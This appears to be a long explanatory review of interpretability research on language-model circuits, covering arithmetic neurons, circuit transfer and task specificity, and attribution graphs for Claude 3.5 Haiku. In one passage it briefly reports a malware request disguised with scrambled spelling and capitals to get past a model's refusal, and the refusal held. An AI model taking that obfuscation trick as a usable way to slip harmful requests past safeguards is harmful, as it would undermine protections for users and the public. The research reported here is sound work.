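Many of these neurons follow simple rules. One activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to whether a number is even, or to its last digit. In an invented example of how such rules can combine, the model is given 226 − 68. One rule adds a point to every number from 150 to 180, another to every number ending in 8, and a third to every number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 gets all three points. Without the first rule, 128 and 188 would tie with it.

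Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the top neurons to at least one such rule. To test the labels, they disabled all the neurons assigned to a rule. Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts to which the rule applied, and by less on other prompts. It didn't fall further partly because other rules still supported the right answer, and partly because a neuron may not respond to every prompt that fits its rule. In another test, they disabled neurons assigned to the rules relevant to each prompt. This lowered accuracy far more than disabling the same number of neurons assigned to irrelevant rules.

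They also compared 50 prompts that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. On the wrong ones, the relevant neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer, even though there were more of them on average, so a shortage of rules doesn't explain the errors. A circuit for "arithmetic" could therefore fail on new numbers even when the wording stays the same, because those numbers depend on a different selection of rules.

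A circuit can also be tested on the same problem in a different format. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) posed the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code in three Llama models. They ranked the neurons separately for each format and kept those that ranked highly in all three. For addition and subtraction in Llama-3-8B, these shared neurons reproduced nearly all of the performance with the other neurons in the later MLP blocks ablated.

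Naganna and colleagues then took calculations that the model got right in one format but wrong as symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying activations from about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of errors in addition and subtraction and 80–85% in multiplication. Copying activations from random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that these failures mostly occur because the same circuit is in a different state, not because the model uses a different circuit.

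The evidence is stronger for a shared final stage than for a shared calculation. Naganna and colleagues copied neurons from layer 16 onward, and at layer 19 a simple classifier could already read the answer from the model's activations more than half the time. Many of the copied neurons were probably writing out an answer that the successful run had already computed. The experiments also left attention heads and earlier layers intact, and these may differ between formats. Naganna and colleagues cite earlier work in which a set of attention connections that carries numbers to the final position failed on word problems and code.

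The shared neurons' labels were only partly stable. Naganna and colleagues assigned each neuron to one or more families of rules and compared the labels across formats. The average overlap between two formats was 0.75, but only 30.6% of neurons had exactly the same labels in all three. That share was 53.9% for addition and 20.1% for multiplication.

### Another mechanism or a missing part

When a circuit fails on new prompts, the transfer score doesn't show whether the model uses another mechanism there or the circuit was incomplete from the start. Suppose two parts, P and Q, can each produce the answer on the original prompts, but only Q works on the new ones. A circuit containing only P is faithful on the original prompts but fails on the new ones, even though the model runs both parts on both sets of prompts. If Q instead does nothing on the original prompts, the circuit fails in the same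 way, but because the model uses a different mechanism on the new prompts.

Ablating P on the original prompts can help show whether the circuit was missing Q or Q belongs to a separate mechanism. If the answer survives because Q supplies it, the circuit was incomplete, and Wang and colleagues' completeness test should have found the gap. Q could be a backup in that case, so researchers should also check whether it contributes in the intact model. If the answer disappears, Q probably belongs to a separate mechanism.

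Some of the transfer failures that Rai and colleagues report may be due to incomplete circuits. Their entity-binding circuit scored only 0.60 on its own task, while the mixed circuit, which has the same number of edges, scored 0.70 on that task, so the search missed a better circuit of that size. If a search on one variant leaves out useful edges, the resulting circuit can fail on another variant even if the model handles both the same way. Repeating the transfer tests with larger circuits would show how many failures remain.

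The two explanations can also both be true. If uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso are right about romantic objects, GPT-2 small uses extra parts on some IOI sentences. A search that averages over all the sentences would tend to drop those parts. The resulting circuit would be incomplete for the task because the model doesn't process every sentence the same way.

A circuit may transfer in only one direction between two variants of a task because one variant is harder. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but the two-number circuit didn't work for three. Adding a third number plausibly requires extra steps, so this failure needn't count against the two-number circuit. To check, a researcher could ablate the edges found only in the three-number circuit while the model adds two numbers. If accuracy fell, the two-number circuit would be missing something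 the model uses to add two numbers.

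## Testing whether a circuit belongs to one task

A circuit can be faithful and necessary for a task and still reveal little about how the model does it. Suppose an early MLP block turns raw tokens into a form that every later layer relies on. A search would put this block in the circuits for both addition and naming capital cities, and ablating it would ruin the model's performance on both tasks.

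To test whether a circuit belongs to task A, researchers can ablate it, measure the damage to A, and compare this with the damage to A from ablating task B's circuit. Because removing enough of any model will harm it, they also need a control, which is a random set of parts from outside the circuit, equal in size and with the same mix of heads and MLP blocks. If ablating the circuit harms A more than ablating the random set does, the circuit matters more than parts picked at random. Researchers can conclude that it matters for A in particular only if ablating it harms A more than ablating B's circuit does.

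### Consistency and specificity

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ran both comparisons on six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about object colours (CopyColors), and the easier and harder sets of ARC science questions. They used five models with two to four billion parameters: Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with its instruction-tuned version, and Qwen3 4B. They scored nodes with EAP-IG and RelP on 1,000 prompts per task and measured accuracy on 200 others. The nodes were either attention heads and whole MLP blocks, or individual MLP neurons.

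For the main results, they took the top 10% of nodes on each prompt as that prompt's circuit. The task's circuit is the set of nodes that appear in at least half of the prompt circuits. They measured consistency as

reuse = average over prompts of (nodes the prompt's circuit shares with the task's circuit) / (nodes in the prompt's circuit)

and specificity as

specificity gap = (accuracy A loses when its own circuit is ablated) − (average accuracy A loses when each other task's circuit is ablated)

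If ablating the addition circuit lowers addition accuracy by 80 points, and ablating the other five circuits lowers it by 50 points on average, the gap is 30 points. A gap near zero means that ablating another task's circuit does about as much damage on average. The paper defines necessity as the extra accuracy lost compared with the random control, as a share of the intact model's accuracy.

| Nodes | Search method | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Mean gap, zero ablation | Mean gap, mean ablation |
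|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

With EAP-IG, the same heads and MLP blocks recur from prompt to prompt, and ablating them does far more harm than ablating the control. But they are no more important to their own task than the parts in another task's circuit are. Neuron circuits are specific to their task, but the neurons that recur make up only about 4% of a typical prompt's circuit.

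The neurons shown to be specific to a task are therefore a small core that recur across prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, the core for addition contains about 850 of the roughly 24,000 neurons in each prompt's circuit. Nobody has shown that the other 23,000 or so are specific to addition.

The cores also differ greatly in size, and the specificity gap doesn't correct for this. The CopyColors core in Gemma 2 2B has about 6,900 neurons, while the other tasks' cores average about 1,200, so ablating it might do more damage simply because it is larger. The harder ARC questions give much better evidence, because their core has only about 170 neurons, compared with an average of about 2,600 for the others, yet ablating it hurts performance on those questions more than ablating the others does.

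### Circuits made mostly of MLP blocks

For heads and MLP blocks, the small gap depends heavily on which components EAP-IG selects. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLP blocks make up 4% of the nodes but 26% to 49% of each task's circuit, and the addition circuit contains all 28 of them. In Gemma 2 2B, the addition circuit contains 24 of the 26 MLP blocks and almost nothing else.

The test has two problems when a circuit contains most or all of the model's MLP blocks. First, a model without most of its MLP blocks will probably fail at everything, in which case the gap is near zero however the model does each task. Second, if a circuit contains every MLP block, no random set from outside it can serve as a matched control, because none can have the same mix of heads and MLP blocks. The necessity scores for these circuits therefore partly reflect the difference between removing MLP blocks and removing heads.

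Smaller circuits avoid some of this problem. Li and Subramani report that gaps stay near zero for most circuits that keep the top 5% of nodes, but with only the top 1%, the addition circuit is specific to its task in most models. The evidence suggests that circuits of the usual size, built from whole MLP blocks, don't isolate a task. It doesn't show that the model does every task the same way.

The search method affects the circuit more than the task does. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks have an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56, while the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task have an overlap of only 0.23. High overlap between tasks may therefore partly reflect which kinds of node a method tends to select. RelP selects fewer MLP blocks, and its circuits overlap less across tasks. But its component circuits aren't a good alternative, since ablating them does only 5.4 points more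 damage on average than ablating the control. Almost all of that gap comes from the two Gemma models, where it is about 13 points, and it is close to zero in the other three.

Li and Subramani found that all six EAP-IG circuits in Llama-3.2-3B share 17 parts, of which 14 are MLP blocks and three are attention heads. If each circuit's MLP blocks were replaced with an equal number chosen at random, all six circuits would share only about three blocks. The large number of blocks in each circuit therefore does not fully explain the overlap.

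They examined the three heads by measuring where each one attends from the last position of the prompt:

- Head 10 in layer 4 puts 76% of its attention on the marker that begins every text. Researchers call such a head an attention sink, and often take this pattern to mean that the head is mostly idle.
- Head 18 in layer 15 puts 74% of its attention on the body of the prompt, and much of that on the tokens the task depends on, such as the digits in addition and the names in IOI.
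- Head 21 in layer 9 divides its attention between the opening marker and the body. On multiple-choice questions, it attends to the answer labels more than about 90% of heads do.

These look like general-purpose roles, but the evidence is only attention patterns on 16 prompts per task. Li and Subramani didn't work out what the 14 MLP blocks do. They suggest that the blocks store knowledge or put tokens into a form that later layers can use.

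### Addition and IOI

The component circuits overlap heavily, but each has parts that another task's circuit lacks. For each pair of tasks, Li and Subramani separately ablated the shared nodes and the nodes exclusive to one task, using only nodes that appear in every prompt's circuit. For five of the six tasks, ablating the shared nodes did the most damage, and ablating the exclusive nodes damaged other tasks about as much as their own, or more.

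Addition was the exception. Ablating its exclusive nodes removed 95% of the accuracy on addition but only 25% of the accuracy on other tasks. This may be partly because addition uses more MLP blocks. On a typical prompt in Llama-3.2-3B, its circuit contains all 28, compared with about 17 for the harder ARC questions.

IOI was the exception at the neuron level. Ablating its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged, so the circuit was neither necessary nor specific. This is less surprising because the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small consists entirely of attention heads, which a circuit of MLP neurons can't include.

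Li and Subramani also repeated the experiments on Gemma-2-2B with features that sparse autoencoders had learned from the residual stream, since such features can capture what heads write. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across IOI prompts left accuracy at 100%, but ablating the top 10% of features on each prompt cut the probability of the right name by a factor of more than 100,000. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, and that the features that pick out the name differ from prompt to prompt. This is plausible, but the second ablation removed at least four times as many features, which could account for some of the difference. A fairer test would be to ablate one prompt's features while running the model on another.

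On the other tasks, features behaved much like neurons. Their average reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons in the same model and at least 91% on every task for heads and MLP blocks. Most of the difference between features and neurons came from addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. The specificity gaps were nearly equal, at 28.3% of the intact model's accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons, though the feature circuits had only about a tenth as many units. The ablation may have missed some of the information it was meant to remove, because it did not remove what the autoencoders failed to reconstruct, which was 53% of the variance at one layer.

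In Gemma-2-2B, no kind of unit showed a gap on Boolean logic, but that result means little. The model gets 51% of these true-or-false questions right, which is close to chance, so there is almost no task performance for ablation to remove.

### The coloured-objects circuit

Earlier work treated overlap between circuits as useful, because if a model solves many tasks with a few common procedures, researchers can learn about all of those tasks by studying one. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) made the most detailed case for this in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They compared IOI with the Colored Objects task in GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of GPT-2 small. A Colored Objects prompt might mention a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model must then give the colour of the pencil.

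Both tasks require the model to detect a repetition and copy one of several options. Both circuits begin with duplicate token and induction heads and end with mover heads. In between, the IOI circuit has inhibition heads, which steer the mover heads away from the wrong name, while the Colored Objects circuit has "content gatherer" heads, which pass along the identity of the object the question is about. Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 are in both, which is the 78% overlap that later papers quote.

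The IOI circuit overlaps much less with circuits for two unrelated tasks. It contains only three of the 18 components in Merullo and colleagues' Greater-Than circuit and four of the 16 in a circuit for naming capitals. MLP blocks can't explain the 78% overlap between IOI and Colored Objects, because that comparison covered only attention heads. Li and Subramani object that papers of this kind don't check whether the shared parts are needed for every task. That objection is weaker here than it would be without the comparisons to unrelated tasks.

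Merullo and colleagues also tried to repair the model. GPT-2 Medium always named one of the three colours in the question but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. The three inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours, and a negative mover head was nearly inactive. They forced these four heads to attend to the two wrong colours, as the heads' roles in IOI would suggest.

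| Heads adjusted | Accuracy on Colored Objects |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover head | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The researchers had to know the right answer to point the heads at the wrong ones, so the higher accuracy isn't an ability the model gained. The negative mover result is the least surprising, since a head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to will help when aimed at wrong answers. The inhibition heads provide better evidence. When the researchers adjusted them, the mover heads paid less attention to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right one. The IOI circuit had let the researchers predict how one group of heads would affect another on a different task, which is evidence that a count of shared heads can't provide.

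The number of shared heads also depends on the model. Of the ten heads with the most direct influence on each task's output, the two tasks share five in GPT2-Large and none in GPT2-XL. Yet several of the top IOI heads in GPT2-XL still act as movers on Colored Objects. Two tasks may therefore share a procedure even when their most influential heads differ, and an overlap in heads does not guarantee that the procedure is the same.

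### Shared algorithm or shared infrastructure

Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, compared three tasks that are more alike: continuing a series of numerals, number words or months. In GPT-2 small, the three circuits share heads that appear to detect members of a sequence and attend to the latest one, and an MLP block that seems to produce the next member. In Llama-2-7B, ablating the heads from any of the three circuits made the model fail on 98–100% of two-digit additions and 92–96% of subtractions. Ablating random heads made it fail on about 33% of the additions and 20% of the subtractions.

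Lan and colleagues conclude that sequence continuation and arithmetic share circuits. That may be right, but a comparison with randomly chosen components can't establish it. Ablating Li and Subramani's EAP-IG circuits also did far more damage than ablating random sets, yet those circuits turned out not to be specific to their tasks. If ablating the sequence heads also stopped the model from naming capitals, the overlap with arithmetic would no longer suggest a shared way of handling numbers.

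In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) show that the overlap between circuits can be a poor guide to how well they work on each other's tasks, even when the tasks are related by design. They trained a small model on ten ways of editing a string and found a circuit of individual activations for each. The circuits for reversing a string, swapping its first and last characters, and moving its first character to the end overlapped more than most (0.36 to 0.42), but they worked less well on each other's tasks than many circuits that overlapped less.

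Testing one circuit on another task can also mislead if the two tasks have similar answers. The circuit for copying a string scored 0.64 for faithfulness on the swapping task, where most characters stay in place, but it scored 0.01 on only the characters that should differ. Mondorf and colleagues also combined the circuits for repeating and reversing a string. Neither circuit alone could write a string and then repeat its last character, but the combined circuit did so 78% of the time. They take this as a sign of some modularity. Adding an equally large random set of activations to either circuit instead would help show whether the result depends on these particular parts.

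Researchers could distinguish a shared algorithm from shared infrastructure by ablating the parts that tasks A and B have in common and testing an unrelated task C. Ablating a shared algorithm should impair A and B but have little effect on C, while ablating infrastructure should impair all three. For IOI and Colored Objects, Greater-Than would be a reasonable choice for C. The low overlap between circuits suggests that the model could still do Greater-Than after the ablation, but Merullo and colleagues didn't test this.

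The tasks should also have different answer formats. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) tests whether attention heads selected on symbolic prompts also influence answers to prompts in ordinary language. Both tasks end in yes or no, so the paper acknowledges that it can't separate a shared way of combining evidence from shared processing of the answer. The same problem affects CopyColors and ARC, whose RelP component circuits overlap by 0.46 to 0.86, because both tasks ask for the letter of an option. Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing pairs of tasks that share only an answer format with pairs that share only a procedure.

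The strongest evidence would be a successful prediction about an intervention, as in the Colored Objects repair. If a head carries the signal "avoid this option" in both tasks, changing that signal should affect later heads in the same way in both. There would be no reason to expect this if the head were only infrastructure that happens to support both tasks.

The distinction between task-specific and general components may still be a matter of degree. Four of the seven mover heads in Merullo and colleagues' capitals circuit also act as movers in the IOI and Colored Objects tasks. A head that copies information to the output is more general than an algorithm for choosing between names, but less general than an MLP block that is necessary for every prompt.

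### Editing a model through its circuits

Some researchers hope to correct a model by changing the parts responsible for an unwanted behaviour. Lan and colleagues warn that an edit to one circuit may affect another if the two share parts. Li and Subramani raise the same concern about methods that rewrite particular weight matrices to change a stored fact. They cite earlier findings that using causal methods to locate a fact doesn't straightforwardly show where to edit it, and that editing methods can change more than the intended fact.

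Li and Subramani's experiments don't measure how much harm it does to adjust an MLP block's weights to change one fact. They zero the entire block, which is far more drastic, and a careful edit could leave most of the block's function intact. The results do show that finding a component in a task's circuit is no evidence that changing it will affect only that task. Li and Subramani add that the findings apply less directly to methods that adjust a direction in a model's activations.

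Neurons are a more selective target, but ablating even specific circuits can cause side effects. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating another task's neuron circuit removed an average of 26% to 31% of the model's accuracy on addition, CopyColors and the two ARC tasks. When reuse is low, editing the recurring neurons may instead miss what the model uses on a particular prompt. On IOI, the model would still get every name right with those neurons disabled.

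## Explaining single prompts in large models

Li and Subramani found that the neurons that matter for a task change a lot from prompt to prompt, so it may be more useful to explain one answer at a time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, introduced the best-known method for doing this in large models, the attribution graph. The graph shows which learned features were active on a prompt and how much each one contributed to the others and to the answer. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model.

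### Replacing the MLP blocks

The features of a sparse autoencoder describe an activation but don't show how an MLP block computed it. A transcoder imitates the block itself. It reads the block's input and learns to produce the same output using only a few active features. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

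a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) · a(1) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) · a(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) holds the activations of that layer's features, and ŷ(ℓ) is the approximation of the MLP block's output. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training reduces the gap between ŷ(ℓ) and the real output, with a penalty that keeps most features inactive.

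The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. The largest for an 18-layer research model has 10 million features, with 88 active on an average token, and an error of about 11.5%. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the research model's MLP blocks with the transcoder, its top next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. They had left out prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence, so 50% isn't the rate for ordinary text.

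Letting each feature write to several layers makes the graphs shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with a separate transcoder for each layer gives a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version replaces the chain with features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it may not match what the model does. In the layer-by-layer graph, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other, and the cross-layer graph can't show that.

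### Building a graph for one prompt

A replacement that gives a different answer half the time can't explain the original's answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct it for the prompt they want to study. They add error terms, which are the differences between the real and imitated MLP outputs on that prompt. They also freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators at their values from the original run. The result, which they call the local replacement model, reproduces the original's activations and output exactly. That match comes from the corrections, so it isn't evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way.

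With those parts frozen, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The contribution along the edge from feature s to feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of s and w(s→t) adds up every route from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. For example, suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" gets 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 from a Texas feature, 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 from a feature for state capitals, and 0.3 from an error term. Its total input is 3.5, and the graph shows where all of it came from. The graph also has nodes for the prompt's tokens and for the possible outputs. Error terms have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the replacement explains them.

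Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges entering each node so that they sum to 1. If A is now the table of rescaled edges, the total influence of each node on every other, along paths of any length, is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

They keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This usually leaves about a tenth of the nodes.

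Researchers then label the remaining features by looking at the text that activates them, and group similar ones by hand into "supernodes". In a prompt about the fictional National Digital Analytics Group, three features respond to "Digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter matters for writing the acronym. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping and found no method that covered all the cases they needed.

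### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues' introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

The graph contains both a two-step route and a shortcut that operates alongside it. In the two-step route, Dallas features activate Texas features, and features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals. The Texas features and this group together activate "say Austin" features, and they also raise the score of "Austin" directly. In the shortcut, Dallas features have direct positive connections to Austin features.

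To check the graph, Lindsey and colleagues changed the features in the original model. Inhibiting the Dallas group weakened the Texas and "say Austin" groups but had little effect on the group that promotes capitals, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the group that promotes capitals made the model give answers that weren't capitals. In a more demanding test, they took the California features active on a matching prompt about Oakland and added them to the Dallas prompt while suppressing the Texas features. The model answered "Sacramento".

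The Sacramento result is the best evidence for the two-step route, because general damage to the model would be unlikely to produce the capital of the state the researchers had inserted. The effects on other features are weaker evidence because some of them are guaranteed. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, so adding its effect at each one could count it several times. To avoid this, the method fixes the MLP outputs over a range of layers. It also freezes the attention patterns. Under these constraints, a feature's direct effect on another within that range has to agree with the graph. Only the indirect effects and the final output can show that the graph is wrong, and Lindsey and colleagues treat the output as the most important check.

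Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to a negative multiple of their usual activation because setting them to zero didn't change the answer enough. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. The shortcut or self-repair could also be keeping the answer in place. A negative value does more than remove information, so a changed answer doesn't show that the model needed the features.

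Arora and colleagues also found the two-step route in a neuron circuit for this task in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Small sets of neurons handle individual steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and adjusting them changes the answer. Their team, model and units all differ from Anthropic's, so the route is unlikely to be an artefact of Anthropic's transcoder. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe broader replications of attribution graphs in a joint effort by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind, though Anthropic's involvement makes this effort less independent.

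### How much of the computation a graph carries

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph's influence comes from features and tokens and how much from unexplained error terms. The completeness score measures this for the inputs to each node, giving more weight to the nodes that matter most for the output. It is unrelated to Wang and colleagues' completeness test. The replacement score includes only influence that can be traced from the output back to the prompt's tokens.

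Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from a feature and 20% from an error term, and the feature gets 80% of its own input from a token and 20% from an error term. The completeness score is 0.80, because each step is 80% explained. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. With four such steps instead of two, completeness would still be 0.80 but the replacement score would fall to 0.41.

This explains much of the advantage of cross-layer transcoders. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the research model completes with "telephone", the cross-layer graph scores 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. The graph built from separate transcoders scores 0.78 and 0.37. The individual steps in this second graph are explained almost as well, but its paths are probably longer.

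Pruning makes a graph easier to read but explains less, since the removed nodes count as errors. Ameisen and colleagues report the following figures for another acronym prompt:

| Influence kept when pruning nodes | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

These scores measure the replacement, so they can't establish whether the original model works the same way. To test that, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the graphs' predictions, finding a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made matching changes to the original model and the local replacement and compared the effects in later layers. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means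 the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. A graph is therefore more reliable for one feature's effect a few layers later than for a long chain of reasoning.

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they add that this is hard to quantify. The figure reflects their own judgement of prompts they chose, so it doesn't estimate how often the method would work on a random sample of Haiku's traffic. They call their published cases "existence proofs" and a biased sample, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In one case study, features for "rabbit" are active at the line break, so Haiku seems to plan the rhyme before writing the line. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not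 always plan, or the transcoder may lack the right features.

### What the graphs leave out

The most serious omission is how attention patterns form. Because the method freezes these patterns, a graph can show what information a head moved but not why the head attended where it did. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended there because the word before it was "Aunt". Research on induction heads had already explained that step. A graph would omit even more of the IOI circuit, since the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend.

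The same problem arises with multiple-choice questions. When Haiku is asked what year World War II ended and answers "B", the graph traces the answer to a feature that responds to tokens following "(b)". It doesn't show how the model selected 1945 as the correct answer. Ameisen and colleagues found "correct answer" features that seem to play a crucial role, but had to look for them separately. They say the graphs can be "essentially useless" when the interesting computation happens in attention. They propose tracing each attention weight to pairs of features, one at the attending position and one at the position attended to, and training interpretable replacements for the attention layers.

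Error terms can also hide the whole mechanism. Haiku refused a request for malware that a user had disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals. But almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. The transcoder probably reconstructs such unusual text poorly.

Inactive features don't appear in the graphs, though their inactivity can determine the answer. Haiku has "can't answer" features, which are active by default until features for familiar people suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to know that the "can't answer" features are off and what turned them off. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". This works when a researcher already suspects which contrast matters,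 but it partly gives up the method's main advantage, which is not requiring a hypothesis in advance.

Labels are another source of error. For two-digit addition, researchers can plot a feature's activation for every possible pair of numbers and see exactly which pairs it responds to. When Ameisen and colleagues labelled the same features from samples of text, they made many mistakes. For example, they labelled a feature as detecting sums ending in 5, when it responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect labels for vaguer concepts, such as kinds of refusal, to be worse.

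Even a transcoder with no errors on its training data might compute the same outputs in a different way and fail on other inputs. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists "the proxy fidelity problem" as an open problem.

### From one prompt to all prompts

An attribution graph holds for one prompt because its activations, error terms and attention patterns all belong to that prompt. But part of each connection between features is the same everywhere. Ameisen and colleagues call this part the virtual weight:

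V(s→t) = (sum of what s writes at the layers before t reads) · (what t reads)

The terms are vectors fixed by training, and their dot product is a single number. On any prompt, multiplying this number by the activation of s gives the contribution s makes to t directly through the residual stream. The edge from s to t in the graph is that contribution plus whatever attention heads carry from s to t.

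A table of virtual weights can mislead about how the replacement model behaves across inputs, because even large weights can have no effect on any text the model is given. Millions of features share one residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so their vectors can't all be at right angles. As a result, almost every pair has some weight between them, including pairs that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues call these connections interference. In a sample of about 150 million tokens, a significant proportion of even the largest positive weights joined features that were never active together. The researchers treat this as suggestive, because some of these pairs might be active together in a larger sample.

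One remedy is to weight each connection by how active the source feature is when the target is active:

TWERA(s→t) = V(s→t) · E[a(s)a(t)] / E[a(t)]

where E is an average over a large body of text. (The name stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution.) Suppose one source has a virtual weight of 0.9 but is never active with the target, while another has a weight of 0.2 and an average activation of 3 when the target is active. The first scores 0 and the second 0.6. For a feature that promotes the names of games, this ranking brought up many more connections that made sense.

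But the correction also changes what the weights mean. Some connections with tiny virtual weights rank highly only because the two features often occur together, so the score partly measures correlation. If one feature reliably stops another from activating, their connection scores zero because the two are never active together. The scores also now depend on the inputs, since the averages come from a particular body of text, and they still leave out all effects carried by attention.

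The other remedy is to consider only features that are active in a narrow domain. Ameisen and colleagues did this for the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and most of the connections in Haiku became interpretable. For example, features for a sum ending in 5 receive input from features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. This intermediate step is needed because a feature's input adds a separate contribution from each number. The inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 therefore have the same total as those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. A feature that is active on the first two sums must also be active on at least one of the others, so no feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers.

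This result covers many prompts, unlike a single attribution graph, but all of the prompts are additions. The features make it difficult to generalise across ordinary text. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each "say during" feature covered only some contexts, and the features became more specific as the transcoder grew. Two graphs can therefore contain different features even when the model uses the same mechanism on both prompts.

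### Query circuits

A researcher can avoid the replacement model by searching the original model for the circuit behind a single prompt, which Wu and Barez call a query circuit. Its nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks. Unlike attribution graphs, it includes the edges that determine where heads attend. They tested the method mainly on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and the harder ARC science questions. The counterfactual prompt keeps the answer options but replaces the question with "Which is the most possible answer?"

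The usual normalised faithfulness score f is unstable on single prompts. For circuits on two marketing questions, it came to 2.15 and −1.57. Neither circuit behaves like the model, but the errors partly cancel and the average is 0.29. Wu and Barez instead use

NDF = 1 − min(|1 − f|, 1)

which is 1 when the circuit matches the model and 0 when it misses by at least the gap between the original and counterfactual prompts, in either direction. Both marketing circuits score 0.

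EAP-IG performs poorly on single prompts. On astronomy questions, it needed about 100,000 of the model's 386,713 edges to do better than a random selection. Wu and Barez noticed that searching on a reworded question sometimes found a good circuit for the original when searching on the original did not. They generate nine paraphrases, extract a circuit from each version, and keep the circuit that scores highest on the original. With 5,000 edges (1.3% of the total), these circuits averaged about 0.6 on MMLU. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, circuits of the same size averaged 0.4.

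These figures should be compared with the scores of random circuits, about 0.1 to 0.2 on MMLU and ARC, rather than with zero. Wu and Barez explain that the options alone lead the model to favour some letters, so a poor circuit can come close to the model's score on a few questions. NDF also can't fall below zero, so large errors on other questions don't offset these chance matches. An average of 0.6 is therefore only about halfway from a random circuit to a perfect one. It also doesn't necessarily mean that each circuit recovers 60% of the behaviour, since some may match the model closely while others fail completely.

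Choosing the best of ten circuits by its score on the prompt being explained also raises the average score. Luck alone can't explain the result, because the best of ten random circuits stayed near 0.2 until the circuits exceeded 50,000 edges. But each circuit has to match only one number on one prompt, and the best of ten good guesses could do that without following the model's mechanism. A fairer test would choose the circuit on one wording of the prompt and score it on another.

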